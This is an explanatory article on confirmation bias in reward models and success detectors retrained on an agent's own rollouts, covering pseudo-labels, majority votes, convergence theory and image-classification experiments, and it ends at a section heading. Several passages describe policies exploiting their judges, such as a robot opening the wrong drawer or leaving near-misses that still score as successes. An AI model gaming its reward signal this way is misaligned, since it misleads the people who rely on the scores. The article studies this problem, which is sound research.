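# Confirmation bias when reward models and success detectors are retrained on an agent's own rollouts

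## Judges trained on the behaviour they score

In reinforcement learning, a software agent attempts a task, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. In chess, the rules of the game supply the score. Few tasks for robots and language models have such rules, so engineers often train a second model to do the scoring, and some keep training it on the agent's own attempts while the agent learns. If a person labels those attempts, the scoring model's mistakes may be caught. If the labels come from the scoring model itself, or from some simple rule, the model can end up being trained on its own early mistakes. Machine-learning researchers call this confirmation bias.

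### Policies, rollouts and judges

A policy is the agent's learned rule for choosing actions or producing answers, and a rollout is one recorded attempt by that policy. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm has to put a small cube in a tray. The policy determines how far to lower the cube and whether to open the gripper, and a rollout records one try from start to finish. For a language model answering a maths question, the policy is the model itself and a rollout is one written solution.

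Here, "judge" means any learned model whose verdicts train or select the policy. A common type is the success detector, which outputs yes or no. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) show a model a short video clip and ask it a question such as "Did the robot successfully place the cube?" The answer can be used as a reward during training or to test a finished policy.

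A reward model gives a number instead. For language models, engineers usually train it on comparisons: a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores R to those choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means A should win about 88% of the time. Training adjusts R until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. The formula uses only differences between scores, so a success verdict also needs a cut-off between pass and fail. For instance, the robotic reward model in *Robometer* (2026) has a separate output for the probability of success, and the system ends the episode as a success once that output passes 0.6.

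A judge makes a false positive when it accepts a failure, such as a cube still in the gripper, hovering just inside the tray. It makes a false negative when it rejects a success, such as a cube resting in the tray behind an arm that blocks the camera. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) extends both terms to graded scores, counting any reward above the correct one towards the false positives and any reward below it towards the false negatives.

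### How the loop runs, and why people close it

One round goes as follows.

1. The policy acts, and the system records its rollouts.
2. The judge scores them.
3. Some of the rollouts receive labels, which state either that an attempt succeeded or failed, or which of two answers was better.
4. Engineers retrain the judge on the labelled rollouts, often together with older data.
5. The policy trains on the new judge's scores, and its next rollouts begin the next round.

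Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, built a loop of this kind on a real arm that had to push a mug onto a coaster. The user supplies photographs of the finished task, and a classifier trained on them rewards the policy according to the probability of success it assigns to each camera image. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the user the image with the highest probability since the last query. The user says whether it shows success, and that label can then be added to the classifier's training set. The robot asks about the highest-scoring image because the policy learns to reach states that the classifier scores highly, so the damaging errors are false positives, which can only occur among high-scoring images.

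The language-model version is called iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the process. The previous round's policy writes two answers to each prompt, a labeller picks one, and a new reward model trains on these comparisons, with or without those from earlier rounds. The policy then maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty that grows as its answers become less typical of the model it started from.

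The case for retraining is that a reward model learns from one batch of answers, and optimisation then moves the policy away from them. As Wolf and colleagues point out, the reward model ends up scoring text unlike anything in its training data. The penalty slows this drift but doesn't stop it. The same problem arises in robotics. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) describes failure detectors written as programs, which need revising each round because a better policy fails in different ways from its predecessor.

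Fresh human labels would solve much of this, but they are expensive to collect. Singh and colleagues estimate that a typical training run produces tens or even hundreds of thousands of recorded states, far too many for a person to label. In their real-robot experiments, a person answered between 25 and 75 queries per run. Du and colleagues note that a new camera position or a new set of objects typically requires a new annotated dataset and another round of training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites both drift and labelling cost as reasons to train a reward model on its own grades of the current policy's answers.

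### Where the labels come from

The easiest source of labels is the judge itself. A label taken from a model's own prediction is called a pseudo-label, and it is wrong exactly where the judge is wrong. If the judge accepts the hovering cube, the next training set includes it as an example of success. The policy's training data can contain the same errors. Robot learning often depends on large collections of episodes sorted by the robot's success detector or by a script that runs at the end, and *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out that each false success enters such a collection as a behaviour to imitate.

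The usual precaution is a confidence filter, which keeps a pseudo-label only if the judge's output is far from the dividing line between success and failure. For example, a system might keep a clip if the judge gives it a chance of success of at least 95% or at most 5%, and discard the rest. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) applies the idea to votes among a language model's answers. The leading answer gets a positive label only if its share of the votes is large enough and its margin over the runner-up is wide enough. Such filters remove mistakes made with low confidence, but they keep confident ones, such as a 99% chance of success for the hovering cube.

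A weak check is a simple labelling rule that is often wrong, but not necessarily in the same way as the judge. In robotics, the classic rule labels every attempt by the robot a failure. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) retrains a classifier each round to separate the user's examples of success from what the policy has just done. If the policy finds a state that fools the classifier, that state becomes a negative example in the next round and stops earning reward. The rule is also nearly always right early in training, because the robot nearly always fails.

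This check, which labels the agent's own rollouts as failures, lets through more false negatives as the policy improves. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) describe the problem in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, using agents that learn from expert demonstrations. Once the agent succeeds regularly, its successes enter the training set as failures, and the classifier has to tell them from the expert's by something other than success. If the agent is perfect, the classifier can only fit irrelevant quirks of the demonstrations.

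The common weak check for language models is a majority vote. The method in *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, samples many answers to a question, treats the most frequent one as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches it and 0 to the rest. This fails when the most frequent answer is wrong. Suppose that ten attempts at a problem give the wrong answer 12 five times, the right answer 15 three times, and two other wrong answers once each. The five answers of 12 are rewarded and the three correct answers are not, so eight of the ten rewards are wrong. Tan and colleagues state the general rule that when the majority is wrong, the error in the rewards equals the majority's share plus the correct answer's share. More agreement on a mistake therefore makes the rewards less accurate. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes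 how this compounds during training, as each update makes the popular wrong answer more frequent and it wins the next vote by a wider margin.

An outside label is one whose correctness does not depend on the judge or the policy, such as a human verdict, an answer key or the cube's position in the simulator's memory. Human raters also make mistakes. Du and colleagues had several raters watch some of the same episodes and settled disagreements by majority. But raters' mistakes have no particular tendency to coincide with the judge's, and retraining the judge does not multiply them. The choice of what to label is a more serious problem. Singh and colleagues' robot requests labels only for the images that score highest, which is a sensible way to find false positives but a poor way to find successes that the classifier has wrongly rejected.

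### What "confirmation bias" means here

In psychology, confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The machine-learning usage goes back to *Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017), a paper on training image classifiers with few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. In the methods the paper sets out to improve, a single model acts as both teacher, producing targets for the unlabelled images, and student, learning from them. Training balances two losses, one for getting the labelled images wrong and one for disagreeing with the model's own targets. Some of those targets will be incorrect, and if the second loss is given too much weight, it outweighs the first and the model stops learning new information. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) describes the result as a model that keeps predicting the same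 targets.

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, cite that earlier paper for the term "confirmation bias". They define it as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels that the network itself predicted, a definition that later work can test. The symptoms they describe are that the model becomes more confident in its wrong predictions and tends to resist new changes. They note that the same problem is also called "noise accumulation".

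The extra confidence comes from training on hard pseudo-labels. Suppose the judge gives the hovering cube a 0.7 chance of success. A hard pseudo-label rounds this up to 1, and the usual loss function pushes the judge's output towards the label in proportion to the gap between label and prediction, here 0.3. Once training has raised the prediction to 0.9, the push is weaker but still upward. A soft pseudo-label stays at 0.7, so it exerts no push on that clip until the prediction moves. Neither label gives the judge the correct target, which is 0. Any correction has to come from other data, such as a true label on a similar clip, and the more confident the judge has become, the more of that data it needs.

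Arazo and colleagues used a fixed set of unlabelled images. For an agent's judge, the policy produces each new batch of data, and training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake.

### Exploiting a frozen judge, corrupting a retrained one

That push does harm even when nobody retrains the judge. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, study a robot told to open the middle drawer, with a reward model that also gives high scores to videos in which it opens the drawer above. They explain what follows with a known result about training under a penalty for drift, of the kind used in RLHF. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the frequency of each rollout by a factor that depends on its score:

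new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the rollouts it competes with. Suppose that fumbled attempts score 0.1, the wrong drawer 0.7 and the right drawer 0.8. If fumbles make up most of the starting behaviour, both drawers gain at their expense, even though the reward model ranks the three outcomes correctly. Wolf and colleagues use the broader term overoptimisation for policies that reach high scores without giving people what they wanted.

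Throughout this process the judge stays fixed, so it would give the same recording the same score on the first day and the last. Only the mix of recordings changes. With confirmation bias, the score of an individual recording changes too. The hovering cube's score rises from 0.7 to 0.9 because the judge has trained on its own verdict, and it would rise even if the policy had not changed.

It is hard to tell from a training dashboard whether the agent is exploiting the judge or the judge itself has become less accurate, because in both cases the judge's scores climb faster than real success. One way to tell is to set aside some recordings with outside labels and rescore them with every new version of the judge. If the verdicts on those recordings stay steady while the agent's behaviour worsens, that suggests exploitation. If the verdicts drift away from the labels, the judge has become less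 accurate.

The distinction matters because the standard fix for exploitation is to retrain the judge on the policy's latest rollouts. This closes the loophole when outside labels mark the upper drawer as a failure, but pseudo-labels mark it as a success. Exploitation also produces many high-scoring false positives, which pass a confidence filter most easily, so a policy that has learned to exploit its judge supplies the data that corrupts the judge.

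Some methods have no separate judge to freeze. When an answer's reward is its share of the vote among the policy's own answers, the scoring rule stays fixed, but a wrong answer that becomes more popular gets a higher reward in the next round. Tan and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop, and it counts as a corrupted judge under the single-recording test.

### Narrowing

The judge's coverage also shrinks. Coverage is the range of behaviour, especially failures, on which a judge has been trained or tested, and a policy that improves stops producing many of those failures. In the tray task, the easy failures are cubes held well above the rim, where the camera shows a clear gap. If learning removes those and leaves some cubes held just below the rim, where the tray hides the gap, the judge scores fewer failures, but a larger share of them are hard to detect. Guan and colleagues call this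 coverage shift, and it requires neither exploitation nor any change in the judge. They distinguish the share of failures that the judge accepts from the number of undetected failures per attempt, which is that share multiplied by the failure rate. The number per attempt can fall while the share rises. Retraining only on recent rollouts carries the shift into the judge's data, because those rollouts no longer include the obvious failures. A confidence filter then thins the remaining data, since attempts near the line between success and failure are either dropped for low confidence or confidently mislabelled and kept.

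## What theory says about when self-labelling corrects errors or keeps them

A judge trained on its own labels can get better or worse, depending largely on how its errors are distributed and whether its data source stays fixed. Most theorems about self-training assume a fixed data source, but in reinforcement learning the policy changes it every round.

### A worked example with near-misses

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 40% of a robot's rollouts are true successes, 30% are near-misses such as the hovering cube, and 30% are plain failures. The judge accepts 95% of the successes, 2% of the plain failures and a fraction b of the near-misses. Each round, the policy shifts towards whatever the judge accepts:

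new share ∝ old share × acceptance rate

With b = 0.6, the judge accepts 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.566 of all rollouts. In the next round, successes make up 67% (0.38/0.566), near-misses 32% and plain failures 1%.

The judge then retrains on its own hard pseudo-labels, which moves b as follows:

new b = b² / (b² + (1 − b)²)

This rule squares the odds of acceptance, so odds of 3 to 2 become 9 to 4, and b rises from 0.6 to 0.69. The idea is that if a judge labels most near-misses "success", retraining on those labels makes it accept even more of them. Over repeated rounds, b climbs towards 1 if it starts above 0.5, falls towards 0 if it starts below, and stays the same if it starts at exactly 0.5. The other two acceptance rates stay fixed.

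| Round | b, from 0.6 | Pass rate | True success | b, from 0.4 | Pass rate | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 57% | 40% | 0.40 | 51% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 86% | 67% | 0.31 | 79% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 92% | 74% | 0.16 | 88% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 95% | 77% | 0.04 | 93% | 98% |

By round 3 the two judges pass almost the same share of rollouts, but near-misses make up nearly a quarter of the rollouts in one run and less than 2% in the other. Someone who saw only the pass rates would probably prefer the worse run.

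In the first run, true success peaks at 77%. From round 3 the judge accepts near-misses slightly more often than successes, so the share of successes slowly falls, and by round 28 near-misses outnumber them. This decline happens because the judge's acceptance rate for successes is fixed at 0.95. If retraining sharpens the judge's verdicts on successes by the same rule, true success settles at about 79%.

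If the judge is frozen at b = 0.6 and only the policy learns, true success reaches 84% after three rounds, 93% after five and 99% after ten. The policy can still learn the task from a judge that accepts most near-misses, because the judge accepts successes more often, but retraining the judge on its own labels removes that difference.

The example treats all near-misses alike, although a real judge might learn to reject some and accept others. It also changes b by the same amount whether near-misses make up 2% or 30% of the training data. In the example, verdicts on one kind of rollout don't affect verdicts on another, so accepting the hovering cube never makes a higher cube more acceptable, and the judge never learns from true successes what a near-miss lacks. The policy never produces new kinds of failure, no penalty slows its drift, and there are no outside labels. The tipping point of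 0.5 follows from the retraining rule, and a real judge may have a different tipping point or none.

### A noisy judge that stays fixed

The policy's half of the example has a more general theory behind it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study language models trained with GRPO, a common algorithm that rewards each answer according to how it compares with other answers to the same prompt. They summarise the judge by a single number, J, which is the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If p is the share of the policy's answers that are wrong, then p changes at the rate

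dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ measures the spread of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. When J is above zero, wrong answers die out eventually, however noisy the judge. A J of 0.5 means that training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect judge. When J is below zero, wrong answers take over. To check this, Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python tasks while corrupting its rewards at controlled rates, and accuracy on held-out tasks rose or fell with the sign of J.

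Naturally occurring errors fit the theory slightly less well. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies false positives from weak code test suites that are in real use. J was well above zero, and the false positives did not multiply in any of three model families. In one family their share fell slightly, as the theory predicts. In the other two it stayed flat, and a planned run of twice the length did not change that. The average also hid some damage, because close to half of the mistaken reward went to real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks.

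Those test suites never retrained the judge. In the near-miss example, J starts at 0.64, then drops to 0.28, 0.12 and −0.01 as b rises from 0.6. Part of the fall comes from coverage shift, which needs no retraining. With a frozen judge, the false positive rate rises from 31% towards 60% as plain failures disappear, but J levels off at 0.35 and falls below zero only when the judge is retrained.

Rad and colleagues mention that the judge's error rates may drift as the policy and judge change together. If they do, the equation gives the direction of learning only at that moment. The first assumption to fail is that the judge accepts every kind of wrong answer at the same rate. If it did, the remaining wrong answers would spread evenly across kinds, but when it accepts some kinds more often than others, the policy's failures concentrate on those.

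### A convergence theorem that assumes reliable labels

One paper offers a proof that retraining on confident labels improves the judge. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, consider a reward model that labels a fixed collection of answers, keeps the labels it is sure of and retrains on them. Their theorem has two assumptions:

1. The initial model classifies answers as good or bad with more than 50% accuracy.
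2. In every round, its confident predictions are correct with probability at least α, where α is above 0.5.

According to the theorem, accuracy never falls from one round to the next, and it converges.

The proof depends mostly on the second assumption, that confident labels are reliable. It assumes this in each round and never derives it from reliability in the round before. Confirmation bias puts that reliability in doubt in later rounds.

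The conclusion doesn't follow even if both assumptions hold. The proof relies on retraining with mostly correct labels to reinforce correct predictions and so raise accuracy. But retraining also reinforces wrong predictions, and α need not exceed the model's current accuracy. The near-miss judge is a counterexample. We count all its verdicts as confident and measure its accuracy on the original mix of rollouts, so that the policy doesn't affect the result. At b = 0.6 it is right about 79% of them: 38 points from accepted successes, 12 from rejected near-misses and 29 from rejected plain failures. Both assumptions hold throughout with α = 0.67, but accuracy drops to 77%, 72% and 69% over the next three rounds and eventually to 67%.

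Because α is an average, labels that are right 67% of the time overall can be wrong almost every time on near-misses. A more useful assumption would require confident labels to be mostly right for each kind of rollout. In the example, that means b below 0.5, where the judge does correct itself. This assumption is much harder to verify, because an engineer would need outside labels for every kind of failure, including kinds nobody has thought of.

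Huang and colleagues also prove a second theorem: PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, will come close to the best possible policy if the reward model's error is at most ε on every possible answer. They connect the two theorems by saying that retraining reduces ε. But the first theorem concerns average accuracy on a fixed collection. A reward model can improve that average while badly overrating a few answers outside the collection, and PPO pushes the policy most strongly toward those answers.

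In their method, the judge finishes retraining before the policy starts to learn, so the policy's learning never affects the judge's training data. If it did, the second assumption would have to hold on each new batch, however many high-scoring false positives the policy had produced.

### When correctly labelled neighbours outvote mistakes

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, derive an improvement from the shape of the data instead of assuming it. They study a classifier that fits pseudo-labels and is also required to give the same answer when the input changes slightly, for example when an image is shifted or recoloured. Two inputs count as neighbours if slightly altered versions of them can coincide.

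The central condition is called expansion. It holds with factor c if every small group V of inputs from one class has a neighbourhood at least c times its own size, or else covering the whole class:

P(neighbourhood of V) ≥ min(c × P(V), 1)

Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a group of failures, and c is 4. The group's neighbourhood then contains at least four times as many failures as the group, so at least three quarters of the neighbourhood is correctly labelled. A classifier that must give neighbours the same label can't match both labels, and it contradicts fewer pseudo-labels by classifying the group as failures.

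The theorem needs pseudo-labels that are wrong on less than a third of every class, and an expansion factor above 3. It then guarantees that

new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × old error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

Here c is at most 1 divided by the highest error rate in any class. The term μ measures how often a slight alteration can change an input's true class, and Wei and colleagues expect it to be tiny. With c = 6 and μ = 0, the error falls to at most 40% of its old level. The guaranteed improvement disappears as c falls toward 3.

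A policy can exceed the one-third limit within one round. At b = 0.6 the near-miss judge accepts 31% of failures, just inside the limit, and the guaranteed reduction in error is at most about 10%. One round later it accepts 67%. Freezing the judge barely helps, because coverage shift alone raises the rate to 58%. This shift removes correctly labelled failures that might have outweighed the mislabelled ones. In a run that starts at b = 0.4, the rate begins at 21%, peaks at 29% and then falls, so it stays within the limit.

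The separation between classes is also at risk. A policy trained to satisfy the judge may produce failures only a few millimetres short of success, which can be a difference of a few pixels on camera. A mislabelled near-miss then has real successes among its neighbours, and requiring the model to treat neighbours alike spreads the wrong label. The theorem covers a single retraining on a fixed distribution of inputs, so its conditions would need rechecking whenever the policy changed.

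### When the data source moves

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) studies self-training when the data changes between rounds. The classifier trains first on labelled examples, then receives a series of unlabelled batches that differ more and more from those examples. It labels each batch itself and retrains on those labels before the next batch arrives.

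The analysis covers linear classifiers that try to keep a margin, meaning a gap of width 1/R between the decision boundary and the data. It assumes that no example needs to move further than ρ from one batch to the next, where ρ is smaller than the margin. Some linear classifier must do well on every batch, and the proportions of the two classes must stay the same. Under these conditions, the loss after T rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

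(2/(1 − ρR))^(T+1) × (initial loss + sampling error)

The reasoning is that a classifier with a margin still labels most examples correctly after a small shift, and a new classifier trained on mostly correct labels regains its margin. But each round can multiply the remaining errors, by a factor of 2.5 if every shift uses up a fifth of the margin. With no sampling error, an initial loss of 0.1% could grow to about 10% after four rounds. After seven rounds the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the loss.

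Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss doubles every two rounds until it reaches a half, even with unlimited unlabelled data, so the exponential growth in the bound can occur under their assumptions. But if the two classes form round Gaussian clouds that move slowly enough, and the classifier begins close to the best one, the same procedure finds the best classifier again after every shift. With no shift at all, the loss grows at most in proportion to the number of rounds.

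Their results also show a drawback of soft pseudo-labels. A classifier's soft labels already match its predictions, so training on them doesn't change it, and it can't follow the data as it changes. Hard labels can entrench mistakes, but they also let the classifier adapt. In an experiment with handwritten digits, successive batches rotated the images further, up to 60 degrees. Accuracy on the most rotated digits was 84% with hard labels and 44% with soft labels.

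A learning policy breaks two of the assumptions. It is supposed to raise the proportion of successes, which in the near-miss example goes from 40% to 67% in one round. It also changes how often different outcomes occur, rather than shifting every rollout a short distance. Kumar and colleagues tested this second kind of change by mixing growing numbers of heavily rotated digits in with nearly upright ones, instead of rotating the digits gradually. Self-training then reached 33.5% accuracy, about the same as the 33.0% it reached without the intermediate batches, compared with 88% under gradual rotation. A robot that lowers its gripper slightly further each round might resemble the gradual case, while one that repeats near-misses and no longer produces plain failures is closer to the mixture.

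More recent theory separates random mistakes from systematic ones. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyses repeated self-labelling in linear regression with more parameters than examples. Each round draws new inputs, labels them with the previous model and fits a new model to the result. The new model keeps only the part of the old one that shows up in those labels. Random noise from the original labels points in no particular direction, so it disappears quickly, while a strong pattern in the data lasts longer. Error on new data therefore falls at first, then rises once most of the noise is gone and further rounds mainly weaken the pattern. In one version of the model, with twice as many parameters as examples and inputs that vary 25 times as much along one main direction as along the others, each round halves the remaining noise and removes about 4% of the pattern,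 leaving roughly 65% of the pattern after ten rounds.

This argument supports self-labelling if retraining stops in time, but it assumes that each batch of inputs is independent of the model's mistakes. Training a policy against the judge breaks that assumption because it favours rollouts that the judge overrates. Even an error that began by chance then recurs in the same direction, so new batches no longer average it out.

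*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that generates data and retrains on what is left after an external verifier discards whatever conflicts with the verifier's own rough knowledge. The filter removes noise, so early rounds can improve the model. In the long run, the model converges on the centre of the verifier's knowledge, including any bias the verifier has. A stricter filter changes how fast the model converges but not where. By this account, a weak check with a consistent bias would keep errors from growing without limit but would pass its bias on to the model.

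The verifier in that analysis never retrains, so the model has a fixed point to converge on. Yi and colleagues also arrange the inputs so that every direction keeps the same number of examples after filtering, which prevents coverage from narrowing. A policy, by contrast, would collect most of its data in the directions the verifier favours, and retraining the verifier on that data would also shift the point the model converges on.

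### Majority votes and self-reward

Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, give a bound on how often a majority vote among a policy's own answers picks the wrong label. Take a question with K possible answers and G independent rollouts, and let Δ be the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. If Δ is positive, then

P(the vote is wrong) ≤ (K − 1) exp(−GΔ²/2)

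The proof compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. Each rollout scores +1 if it gives the correct answer, −1 if it gives that wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The expected score is at least Δ, and the wrong answer can tie or win only if the average score over the G rollouts is zero or less. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average of independent, bounded numbers is to stray far from its expected value, the probability of this is at most exp(−GΔ²/2). Summing this over the K − 1 wrong answers gives the bound.

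A narrow lead requires many rollouts. With four possible answers and a lead of 0.2, the bound is 83% for 64 rollouts, which is almost no guarantee, and 1.8% for 256. With a lead of 0.5, the bound for 64 rollouts falls to 0.1%.

If the most common answer is wrong, the same proof shows that adding rollouts makes the vote more likely to pick it. In the earlier problem with four answers, the policy gives 12 with probability 0.5 and the correct answer, 15, with probability 0.3. Applying the proof to 12 instead of 15 shows that a vote among 256 rollouts picks 12 with probability at least 98%. Vakada and colleagues found that votes became more accurate with more rollouts on a batch of 64 maths problems, but average accuracy can rise even while votes get worse on the problems where a wrong answer is the most common.

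The independence assumption can still hold when the policy chooses the data, since the policy can sample its answers independently within a round. But the bound also treats Δ as fixed, and training on the vote changes it. If one update doubles the weight of the leading answer, 12 goes from 50% to 67% and 15 falls from 30% to 20%, so Δ falls from −0.2 to −0.47. If 15 had led by the same margin, Δ would have risen from 0.2 to 0.47. A margin of zero is therefore a tipping point, like b = 0.5 in the near-miss example. Training on other questions could still correct the error if it teaches the policy something that puts 15 ahead. The bound considers each question alone, so it can't be used to predict whether that happens.

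Rewarding a model for its own confidence leads to the same tipping point. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a language model whose reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that answer. Under a drift penalty of strength β = 1, the ideal update makes each answer's new frequency proportional to the square of its old one. With only two possible answers, this is the retraining rule from the near-miss example.

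Their main theorem is that, with enough data and rounds, the model gives nearly all its probability to its top answer on most questions. The effect of a starting model with low confidence in its top answer fades exponentially with the number of rounds. The top answer is the one the model gives the highest probability, whether or not it is correct, so a model that answered 12 to every question would satisfy the guarantee. Squaring probabilities also preserves their order, so under ideal updates the top answer never changes.

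The theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, the model converges to certainty whether its top answer is right or wrong. That is narrower than the paper's description of the result as a safeguard against a flawed initial model amplifying its own biases. Unlike in most of the other results, the policy supplies the data, because the current model generates each round's answers. The questions stay fixed, and the proof assumes that the model always keeps some minimum confidence in its top answer and a clear gap between that answer and the next.

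## Image-classification experiments with known labels

Image classification gives the cleanest measurements of confirmation bias because the true labels are known. Researchers take a fully labeled dataset, hide most of the labels from the learner and keep them for scoring. They can count the wrong pseudo-labels, check how confident the model is in each one, and change one part of the training while keeping the rest fixed. On a robot, the same measurement would need an outside label for every rollout. The set of images also stays fixed, so a rising error rate can't come from a policy that has learned to exploit the model.

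### Pseudo-labels with and without safeguards

Arazo and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation and gave the network labels for only 500 or 4,000 of the others.

1. The network trains on the labelled images alone for ten epochs, or passes through the data.
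2. It predicts a probability for every class on each unlabelled image, and these probabilities become soft pseudo-labels.
3. It trains for one epoch on the true labels and pseudo-labels together.
4. Its predictions from that epoch replace the old pseudo-labels, and step 3 repeats.

The loss has three parts:

loss = mismatch with the labels + 0.8 × R_A + 0.4 × R_H

R_A deals with a shortcut. Early in training most predictions are wrong, and the network can reduce its loss by putting every image in the same class. If p is the share of images that each class should have (a tenth in CIFAR-10) and h is the average probability that the network gives the class, then

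R_A = Σ p × log(p / h), summed over the classes

R_A is zero when the predictions are spread evenly across the classes, and it grows as they concentrate on one class. R_H is the average entropy (uncertainty) of the individual predictions, so reducing it pushes each prediction towards a single class, which soft pseudo-labels alone don't do. But this makes wrong predictions more confident as readily as right ones, and R_A is needed to keep the classes balanced. With 500 labels, a weight of 0.1 on R_A and 2 on R_H gave an error of 84%, close to the 90% expected from guessing.

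Arazo and colleagues then added two safeguards. The first, mixup, blends pairs of images and their labels, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% truck gets a label with the same proportions. This discourages extreme confidence and makes it harder to fit any one wrong label exactly. The second puts at least 16 truly labelled images in each batch of 100. With 500 of the 45,000 images labelled, an ordinary batch contains about one, and pseudo-labels outnumber true labels by 89 to 1. The minimum of 16 reduces that ratio to about 5 to 1.

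| Validation error | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labelling | 52.44% | 11.40% | 48.54% |
| With 16 true labels per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% | 46.60% |
| With mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
| With both | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |

With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, mixup accounts for nearly all of the reduction in error. With 500, neither mixup nor a minimum number of true labels per batch is enough alone, but together they remove about three quarters of the errors. Raising the minimum to 64 increased the error to 19.40%, perhaps because the network then trained on the same 500 images too often.

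Some of mixup's benefit is unrelated to confirmation bias. In a slightly different set-up without pseudo-labels, it reduced test error from 43.6% to 37.6% with 500 labels and from 19.3% to 15.9% with 4,000. To measure the bias, Arazo and colleagues tracked how certain the network was about the images it got wrong. Their measure is 2.3 when the network is undecided between all ten classes, and about 4.2 when it gives one class 91% and the others 1% each. The measure rose sharply during naive training, and mixup reduced it. With 500 labels, enforcing the minimum number of true labels reduced it further. Mixup also makes a network less certain of its correct answers, so lower certainty is better evidence of reduced bias when the error also falls, as it did here.

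How well the safeguards worked also depended on the network. With both in place and 500 labels, another architecture, Wide ResNet-28-2, still had an error of 29.50%. Adding dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, reduced the error to 14.14% at a rate of 0.1, but at a rate of 0.3 the error was 30.56%. Arazo and colleagues could tell which rate worked better because they had 5,000 labelled validation images, ten times the number of labels used for training. Someone with only 500 labels in total would have much less information for choosing the rate.

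### Scarce labels and early mistakes

Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, studied training with even fewer labels. They first trained a small network on two interlocking crescents of points, one per class, using FlexMatch, a method that adjusts its confidence filter for each class. Pseudo-labels ended up about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 true labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. After the first 25 of 200 training iterations, the network corrected few of its remaining mistakes.

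One experiment tested whether early mistakes matter most by adding pseudo-labels from a clustering algorithm for five epochs, starting either at the beginning of training or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Averaged over 20 runs, the extra labels helped most at the beginning. This fits the idea that wrong labels become entrenched early, although the network also has less time to benefit from labels added later.

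The same drop appears with photographs. On CIFAR-10, FlexMatch's accuracy fell from about 95% with 40 labels to 59% with 10. Wen and colleagues tried two remedies in the 10-label case. One grouped similar images, spread each true label through its group and added the resulting labels to the network's own predictions early in training. The other chose which ten images to label, favouring typical members of each group.

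| Ten labels on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy without early labels | Accuracy with early labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of images | 58% | 68% |
| Deliberate choice | 77% | 83% |

These are averages of three runs, and the standard deviation was 13 to 16 points when images were chosen at random, so the benefit of the early labels is uncertain in that case. The choice of images made a larger difference than the early labels did. The early labels were only about 71% accurate when images were chosen deliberately, and using them for too long limited the network's improvement.

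Pretraining and newer filters have not removed the drop in accuracy when labels are scarce. In *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran five methods on CIFAR-100 with networks pretrained on a large image collection. Going from two labels per class to one raised every method's error by 16 to 22 percentage points. The best method's error rose from 21% to 38%.

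How long a model trains on one set of pseudo-labels also matters. In a speech experiment, *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) compared 3, 10 and 50 epochs between relabelling rounds. With 50 epochs, the pseudo-labels' F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, fell from about 0.45 to 0.24 on one task, emphasis detection. Ten epochs gave the most consistent results. A judge's verdicts may get worse in the same way if it trains for a long time on each batch of them.

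### What a confidence filter discards

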